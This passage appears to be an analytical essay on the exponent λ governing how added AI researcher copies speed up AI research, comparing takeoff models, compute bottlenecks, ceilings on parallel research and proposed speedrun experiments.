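In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland reach a similar figure by intuition. They guess that an AI company with a fifth of the usual staff, a fiftieth of the usual time and no researchers of above-median ability would progress at most a tenth as fast as a normal company. They also imagine the opposite change, from 4,000 people to 200,000 copies that match the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast, and guess that progress would be about 20 times as fast.

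Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding by using a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fiftyfold increase over the second range therefore contributes a factor of only about three. They also assume that developers have already overcome the copies' lack of diversity, so their estimate isn't evidence of whether that problem is serious.

### Copies that compete with their own experiments

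Adding researchers, human or AI, leaves less computing power for each one's experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would do about 216 times as much research, which gives a λ of 0.78 from this loss alone.

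People would face this loss too, but copies add to it because they run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. Suppose a company raises the share of its chips that run AI researchers from 20% to 60%. This triples the number of copies but halves the computing power for experiments. With Forethought's values, progress would slow by about 2%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise treat computing power for experiments as a separate input, so copies that can fully replace human researchers may not be able to replace their experiments.

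### Evidence and analogy

| Loss | Copies compared with people | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | Probably more, if copies of one model choose their own tasks | Measurements of ideas and agents' logs, but few direct comparisons with people |
| Coordination cost | Less when copies join; unclear in large groups | The first follows from how software works; experiments with up to about 100 agents show that costs remain |
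| Serial work | Less for thinking, the same for experiments | Arithmetic, given how fast the copies run |
| Falling talent | None | Follows from copying, but the size of the human loss is a guess |
| Scarce inputs | More, if copies and experiments share chips | Economic models and interviews |

The claims about very large groups rest mostly on analogy. Nobody has observed a thousand Avas or a hundred Einsteins at work, and the giant researcher is a metaphor for a system that shares knowledge far better than current agents do. Trammell's prediction that AI teams will become more diverse than human ones depends on future training methods.

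Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would give a λ for agents on that problem. To compare it with the human λ, researchers would also have to vary the number of people working on the same problem, while giving each person the same computing power for experiments.

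## Takeoff models: the exponent they assume and how much it matters

Nobody has measured λ for very large groups of AI researchers, so people who forecast AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research, must assume a value or find a way to do without one. They mainly ask whether better software alone, on fixed hardware, could produce a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, called a software intelligence explosion.

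### From better software to more researchers

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort rises in proportion to the level of software, A. Chan and colleagues put this into the idea production function and find that the growth rate of software becomes

Ȧ/A = c · A^(λ−β)

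where c is a constant. Better software supplies more researchers, which speeds up growth by an amount that depends on λ. It also uses up the easier improvements, which slows growth by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates. If β is larger, growth slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Forecasters usually write the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r is the ratio λ/β.

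The condition is the same if better software makes AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, as long as each gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, because a very large number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

Past growth reveals only r, the ratio of λ to β, so anyone who lowers the exponent λ has to lower β in the same proportion, which leaves r unchanged. If β stayed at 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would turn an explosion into a slowdown.

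What changes is the speed. Since β equals λ/r, the growth rate is

Ȧ/A = c · A^(λ(1 − 1/r))

A lower λ makes the growth rate respond less to each software improvement, whether r is above or below 1. It also shrinks the jump in progress when AI labour first multiplies.

### A thousand times the labour

Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every six months. The company then replaces its researchers with AI systems that supply 1,000 times as much research labour, and from then on this labour grows in proportion to the software's efficiency. No other constraint, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows the research.

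| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in the rate of progress | 8 times | 32 times | 178 times |
| Doublings of software before the pace doubles again, if r = 1.2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient, if r = 1.2 | 6 months | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient, if r = 0.8 | 10 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |

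At the old pace, the same improvement would have taken five years. Over this range, λ matters more than whether r exceeds 1. With λ at 0.75 and r at 0.8, the improvement takes three weeks, even though progress slows from the first day. With λ at 0.3 and r at 1.2, it takes six months, although progress accelerates throughout. So an r below 1 doesn't imply that progress after automation will be slow.

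The shortest times aren't realistic, because a single large training run can take three months or more. The calculation also keeps λ constant while labour grows a millionfold, and Trammell objects that no constant exponent can describe such a fast increase.

### Models that do without a value

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would accelerate, so they mainly need r. To estimate it, they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between about eight months for training a model and four for running one. If research staff double every ten months, roughly the growth rate that Tadepalli uses, r is about 1.7. Using only the training estimate gives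 1.25, and using only the running estimate gives 2.5.

Tadepalli also gives λ no value, but divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any AI labour.

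Each part has its own version of r. λ appears in both versions, but Tadepalli calculates them from observed growth rates, so λ drops out and isn't one of the six inputs to the simulations. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs.

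This is a sound way to avoid an unknown parameter, but it shows only whether progress would accelerate. Estimating how large the initial jump would be, or how many months the acceleration would take, still requires choosing a value of λ.

### Models that assume one

The best-known value of λ is 0.7, the default in Davidson's 2023 model, where λ is called the parallelization penalty. Open Philanthropy published the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and built a website where visitors can change the model's settings. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website.

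In the test Kannegieter reported, lowering the penalty, λ, to 0.1 delayed full automation by only five years. One likely reason is that the model assumes the algorithms of 2020 would be good enough for very advanced AI if developers had enough computing power. Companies in the model can therefore make a lot of progress by buying more chips, even if extra researchers add little. The test also measured the date of full automation, but λ has its largest effect after that date, when the number of AI researchers jumps.

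Davidson and Houlden need a value for λ because they forecast how fast and how large an explosion would be. They use 0.6 in their Forethought paper, but concede in a footnote that there is no good evidence for it and refer readers to the parallelization penalty in the 2023 model. The two values therefore don't support each other.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their simulations set the initial jump separately, between 2 and 32 times with a median of 8, so λ affects only progress after the jump. It does so through a parameter p, which is λ multiplied by the share of software progress due to research labour. If that share is one half, p is 0.3. Each time software doubles, the pace of progress doubles p(1 − 1/r) times.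 If r is 2.5, software has to double between five and six times for the pace to double once. At the lowest p they consider, 0.15, it has to double 11 times, and at the highest, 0.6, about three times.

λ also enters one of the methods Davidson and Houlden used to estimate the jump, the one that gave 15 times for 30 copies of each researcher that think 30 times as fast. The same method would give about 8 times with λ at 0.2, and 30 times with λ at 1. The range is fairly narrow because λ doesn't reduce the gain from faster thinking, and because half of progress in the model depends on experiments.

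MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. They use a λ of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues also tried as a check on their results, and the claim depends heavily on this value. Suppose the world's research effort has been growing 5% a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's upper limit for the present rate, and then jumps to a higher level and stays there for ten years. To fit a hundred years of progress at the old pace into that decade, the jump would have to be about 530-fold if λ is 0.75, 2,000-fold if it is 0.5 and 36,000-fold if it is 0.3.

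Even differences this large may amount to only a short delay if AI labour grows fast enough. At tenfold growth a year, research effort rises from 530 to 36,000 times its starting level in less than two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, so a low λ would probably delay their "century in a decade" without preventing it.

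### A value above 1

Chan and colleagues use empirical values, averaging the central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

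A λ of 1.40 would mean that researchers speed each other up, which is hard to believe for very large groups. When Erdil and colleagues estimated λ from author counts in similar fields, their values above 1 mostly reflected their prior assumptions. Ho and Whitfill stress that their measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect, and their ranges for r include values below 1 for two of the three fields.

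The high λ makes progress accelerate much faster. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.5, progress takes about 44 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast, and about six years if λ is 0.3. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so their calculation leaves out the initial jump. If λ were 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress more than ten times as fast.

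The last column of the table combines Kannegieter's test with calculations from the models' equations.

| Model | λ | Basis for the value | Effect of a change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | Davidson considers estimates from human data too low for equally able copies | From 0.7 to 0.1, full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 |
| Eth and Davidson | Not needed for the threshold | Growth of software compared with growth of research effort | None on whether progress accelerates, if r is fixed |
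| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | The 2023 model | From 0.6 to 0.3, software has to double twice as often before the pace doubles |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | The same value as Bloom and colleagues' check | From 0.75 to 0.5, a century in a decade needs about four times as much research effort |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | Average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates | From 1.40 to 0.5, a tenfold acceleration takes 44 months instead of 17 |
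| Tadepalli | No value | Data reveal only ratios that include λ | None, because both ratios come from growth rates |

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and economic growth, includes a value of 0.61 that looks like a duplication exponent but measures how easily tasks can replace one another. Tadepalli borrows this value, which limits what AI can achieve while some research tasks still need people. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, Tadepalli's equations imply that even unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most about 370-fold. The duplication exponent, λ, then applies to that total, so with λ at 0.5 progress would be at most 19 times as fast.

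Forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model behind AI 2027. Much of the difference comes from assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation. Speed-ups could be small because extra AI labour has diminishing returns, or because there are tasks AI can't yet do.

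### How a low λ can make an explosion more likely

The claim that λ doesn't affect the threshold assumes that AI labour will grow by adding researchers, as the human labour used to measure r did. But better software can also make each AI researcher think faster, and λ doesn't reduce the gain from speed. In an online discussion before his paper with Eth appeared, Davidson argued that a lower λ therefore makes an explosion slightly more likely.

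If λ is low, the growth of the human workforce in recent years added little effective research. Software still improved at the observed rate, so each unit of effective research must have produced more improvement than the headcount suggests. AI labour that grows partly through speed would lose less to crowding than the human workforce did, so it would benefit more from these high returns.

Suppose r is 0.9 when measured from headcount, and four doublings of software bring three doublings in the number of AI researchers and one in their speed. If λ is 1, doubling speed contributes as much as doubling numbers, so r stays at 0.9 and progress slows. The ratio that determines whether progress accelerates rises to about 1.0 if λ is 0.7, and to about 1.24 if λ is 0.4. A forecaster who lowers λ therefore expects a smaller jump from extra copies, but may have to expect progress to accelerate afterwards.

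### A thousand researchers or one fast one

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt used the λ of 0.7 from Davidson's 2023 model and put the chance that an explosion is feasible at roughly 50%. Davidson replied with a median estimate of 0.4. He acknowledged that there was little evidence for any value and mentioned that Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, saw some support for values as low as 0.2.

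Greenblatt found a λ of 0.4 implausible if it applied all the way down to a single person. It would mean that 1,000 average OpenAI researchers achieve only as much as one of them working at 16 times normal speed. A λ of 0.2 would be even stranger, because one researcher at four times normal speed would then match all 1,000. But Greenblatt thought 0.4 quite reasonable for the last tenfold increase in researchers, where it means that 1,000 achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's median for the increases most likely to matter was about 0.55.

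Greenblatt's two judgments are consistent if λ falls as a group grows. For example, if λ is 0.8 from 1 to 100 researchers and 0.4 (Davidson's value) from 100 to 1,000, one researcher would have to work 100 times as fast to match 1,000. The average λ over the whole range would then be about 0.67.

The comparison makes the exponent easier to judge, but it relies on intuition about a kind of researcher nobody has observed. One person working at 16 times normal speed would not have to coordinate with anyone, but would have only one person's skills. The answer also depends on whether this researcher gets all of OpenAI's chips or only one employee's share. With all of them, the researcher could run far more experiments for each idea than any of the thousand researchers could.

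Davidson has used at least three values for λ: 0.7 in 2023, 0.4 in this exchange and 0.6 in the later paper with Houlden. Greenblatt moved from 0.7 to about 0.55 within one discussion. These are careful guesses by people who know the literature well, yet with 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and 126 times as fast if it is 0.7.

### Computing power inside or outside λ

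Greenblatt eventually suspected that he and Davidson meant different things by λ. Greenblatt wanted to know how much extra workers are worth compared with faster ones, but Davidson's number might also include the effect of limited computing power.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, λ is 0.6 and computing power for experiments is a separate input, equal in importance to labour. If a company adds AI researchers but no chips for experiments, progress rises with their number to the power of 0.3 (the parameter p). A thousand times as many researchers then make progress about 8 times as fast, whereas an exponent of 0.6 would make it 63 times as fast. An economist who measured only the number of researchers and the rate of progress at this company would report a λ of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

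The same correction may account for much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Davidson. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives labour an exponent of about 0.6. If λ is 0.55 for labour alone, adding researchers without adding chips raises progress with an exponent of 0.33 (0.6 × 0.55). Davidson's exponent is 0.4, so if it already included computing limits, Greenblatt was slightly more pessimistic about adding researchers.

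Computing power also affects the threshold. Laboratories' chips and staff have both grown quickly, so some past software progress came from running more experiments. Suppose the ratio r is 1.5 when research effort includes both labour and chips, and labour accounts for 60% of that effort. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and the relevant ratio falls to 0.9. The same history is therefore compatible with progress accelerating if chips keep pace with AI labour and slowing if they don't. Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of their equation for simplicity, but acknowledge that estimates from a period of rapid chip growth may overstate r. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so the 49% doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments.

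Models also differ on whether λ applies to speed. The 2023 model applies its penalty to all research input, so a tool that makes everyone twice as fast raises progress 1.6-fold, just as doubling the staff would. When Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial jump, they apply λ only to the number of copies, so at the same λ, a speed increase raises progress more in their estimate than in the 2023 model.

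Someone who uses one model's λ in another can therefore count the same loss twice. If Davidson's 0.4 already includes the effect of limited computing power, using it in a model where labour accounts for half of research effort counts that limit again and reduces the exponent to 0.2. A thousand times the labour would then make progress 4 times as fast instead of 16.

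## Models in which parallel research reaches a ceiling

If λ is constant, however low, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any span of time. The team at the robot factory could do a year's work in ten minutes if it were two million times as large with a λ of 0.75, or about 600 billion times as large with a λ of 0.4. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes a model in which today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once.

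Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. Even a laboratory with a great many chips couldn't avoid this choice by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are too many. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each. Just storing all the possible versions would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

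### The scarcer of two inputs

In Trammell's model, two things can limit research. One is raw research effort, R. The other is parallelization technology, P, the tools and methods that set how much effort researchers can use productively at once. Whichever is scarcer determines effective research:

effective research = min(R, P)

Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's software for agent teams, which lets one project use more computing power at once.

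Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough tools for 20,000. It then replaces the researchers with a million equally able AI copies. If effective research takes the place of R in the Jones equation and λ is 0.6, progress becomes 6 times as fast, compared with 63 times without the limit. The marginal λ is 0.6 up to 20,000 researchers and zero after that.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, we can learn little about P from historical data, because P was rarely the scarcer input.

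After automation, better software supplies more AI researchers, and the outcome depends on how fast P improves. If P keeps up with research effort, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If P lags behind research effort but outpaces the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If P improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

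The table illustrates these cases with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.5. Software initially doubles every month, each doubling doubles the number of AI researchers, and P is just sufficient on the first day.

| Rise in P per doubling of software | Change in the pace of progress per doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 15% faster | 6.5 months |
| 80% | 8% faster | 12 months |
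| 59% | None | Never |
| 40% | 7% slower | Never |

In this example, effective research has to rise by 59% with each doubling of software just to offset the growing difficulty of ideas. Under the model, better software alone still can't produce an explosion if r is below 1, but passing the usual test of an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Forecasters also need to know how quickly P improves, which Trammell notes researchers have barely studied.

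### Amdahl's law

The partly serial project in the first section also had a ceiling. It followed Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, uses to explain why adding processors to supercomputers eventually stops helping. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a share f of the work goes S times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole project goes

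1/(1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole project only about 65% faster. For N researchers who divide the parallel part perfectly, S equals N. If a tenth of the work is serial, no number of researchers is more than ten times as fast as one.

Better tools can raise this limit by shrinking the serial part. Suppose one engineer would need 100 weeks to improve the robot factory, including ten weeks for five trials on the production line that each depend on the one before. Trammell suggests that an accurate simulator of the line would let engineers test in parallel. If simulations that the team could divide up replaced the first four trials, only two weeks of serial work would remain, and the maximum speedup would rise from 10 to 50. The simulator would make a team of ten about 1.6 times as fast, but a team of a thousand nearly five times as fast. A company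 that automates its research would therefore have much more reason to invest in such tools than it has now.

Parallel experiments can replace serial ones in AI research too. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs in the cloud, gave an AI agent 16 GPUs to improve a training script. The agent tested six model widths in one round instead of six separate rounds. It took about 8 hours to match a result that, according to a simulation, would have taken about 72 hours with one experiment at a time. By Amdahl's law, a ninefold speedup from 16 GPUs corresponds to about 5% of the work being serial, which would limit the speedup to about 19-fold with any number of GPUs.

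The law takes the serial share as given, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because bottlenecks may change as AI improves. Tadepalli derives a ceiling that does move. If L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily tasks replace one another, then research capacity with unlimited computing power is

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the ceiling rises from about 370 times L when AI can do 90% of the tasks to about 134,000 times L when it can do 99%. These limits are far higher than Amdahl's because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, and extra output on other tasks can partly substitute for work on those. This ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, but Trammell's remains because fully automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

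### Many researchers on one product

An older growth model, Young (1998), comes close to a ceiling for a different reason. It is a second-wave endogenous growth model, in which a larger population develops more products instead of putting more researchers on each one. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that almost all of these models have the strange implication that an economy could grow explosively just by concentrating its research on fewer and fewer products, which any country or company could have tried.

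Young's model avoids this because extra researchers on a single product achieve very little. Progress on the product rises roughly with log(log(number of researchers)). With natural logarithms, and leaving out a fixed cost in the model, going from a thousand researchers to a million speeds up progress by only about 36%, equivalent to a λ of about 0.04. The model has no strict upper limit on the speed of progress. Trammell also considers an extreme version in which efficiency in making any given product can't grow faster than a certain rate, whatever the number of researchers.

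Even then, overall economic growth could accelerate. If robots build more robots and the efficiency of building them grows exponentially, the number of robots grows faster than exponentially. Researchers can also move to new products. In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), firms improve their technologies until they run out of ideas. New firms whose technologies have more room for improvement then replace them, which keeps growth steady. But moving to new products does less for a software intelligence explosion, which needs progress in the particular technologies that make AI researchers better or more numerous.

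### The time one loop takes

Trammell describes a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that runs the next AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks how long each cycle of such a loop takes, which he calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for designing a better training process, to decades for inventing a new way to make chips.

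Many takeoff models treat progress as continuous, and when r is above 1 their equations reach infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects this literally, but it means that progress accelerates without limit until something outside the model stops it. Ord shows that if progress comes in separate steps, it can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period. How much each loop achieves hardly matters, as long as total progress grows without bound.

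Ord illustrates this with a model from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, then after the first five, each doubling takes a month. Computers are 64 times as fast at the end of the fourth year as at the start, and their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 each year.

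Extra researchers can make each loop achieve more, but they can't shorten its serial steps. Growth could still accelerate if every loop took the same time, provided that successive loops multiplied the software's efficiency by 2, then 4, then 16. Trammell's ceiling would prevent this if P improved too slowly. Ord thinks it plausible that each loop would bring the same percentage gain. Progress would then speed up while automation shortened the loop, settle into fast exponential growth and eventually level off.

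Ord argues that we can't tell from measurements over a limited range whether growth will keep accelerating, because that depends on what happens far outside the range. He therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### How much a ceiling would matter

Parallel research could have a ceiling that is too high to change a forecast much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Trammell's point that the tasks easiest to do in parallel may go first, but its calculation holds λ constant at 0.75. With effective research effort growing about fivefold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at the present pace. By the end of the decade, research effort would be about ten million times its starting level. If we cap effort at 1,000 times its starting level in the same equation, the decade still brings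 about 120 years of progress, and with a cap of 100 times it brings about 70.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, where growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But the bottlenecks they model come from tasks that AI can't yet do, so the result doesn't address an objection about tasks that AI can do but can't divide.

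Replacing people with AI may also raise the ceiling. Trammell expects a large one-time jump, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. If the company in the earlier example could coordinate a million copies instead of 20,000, progress would be 63 times as fast after all. Ten million copies would not speed it up further, whereas if λ were constant, they would make it 251 times as fast.

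Faster or smarter researchers can get around part of the limit. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on an online forum, cites Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of such work, both taken from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Einstein took about eight years, but a researcher who thought 100 times as fast could do that much thinking in a month. Better judgment also shortens serial work that involves experiments. An AI system that chose its experiments well enough to need five rounds instead of ten would finish in half the time, even if each round took as long as before.

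*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Naam expects even billions of copies of today's models to struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing those problems up. He also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

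If tokens measured effort and experiments measured progress, that would give a λ of about 0.1. But experiments need chips, so a shortage of chips could explain much of the gap. Naam's projection to a billion agents goes far beyond the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, splitting 100 agents into teams of ten raised their scores, so better organisation had already increased the number of agents that could work usefully.

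### Two tests on a small language model

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training took 45 minutes on eight GPUs in early 2024, 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

In the first test, researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same fixed period and look for the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or take more effort to coordinate than they contribute. They would then improve the coordination tools and measure how far that size moved to estimate how quickly P can grow. The period has to be fixed because improvements get harder to find as the record falls, which could otherwise be mistaken for crowding.

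Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows that agents can do this work. Over two weeks, two AI coding agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the task that counts training steps. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. The gain was only 2%, so groups that started from the current record might all score about the same. Starting from an older, slower script would leave more room for differences. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, but the estimate doesn't show how that cost changes with the number of people working at once.

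The second test is whether past improvements were separable. Trammell suggests it in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the model. If two changes each cut training time by 10% on their own and by 19% together, different people could have found them simultaneously. If neither change helps alone but together they cut training time by 30%, people probably had to find them in sequence.

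In a separate analysis, METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. The list includes likely examples of improvements that depended on earlier ones and of improvements that didn't. Researchers could have upgraded to a newer version of the PyTorch software library whatever the rest of the script looked like, but they could lower a limit on the model's outputs from 30 to 15 only after someone had introduced the limit. If the longest chain of dependent improvements among 58 was 12, and every improvement took equally long to find, unlimited researchers could have found them all at most about five times as fast as if they had been found one at a time.

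The test is feasible, since trying all 1,653 pairs of 58 improvements on the original script would take about 10,000 GPU-hours at 45 minutes a run, less than the roughly 14,000 that Prime Intellect's agents used. The results would need careful interpretation, because a large group can find some combinations without going through them in sequence, as SkyPilot's agent did by testing many settings together. But the number of runs rises steeply with the number of changes, since 100 possible changes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

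Both tests would probably overestimate the ceiling for research on the largest models. A speedrun experiment takes minutes, so agents can complete hundreds of rounds a day, while a single training run for a leading model can take months.
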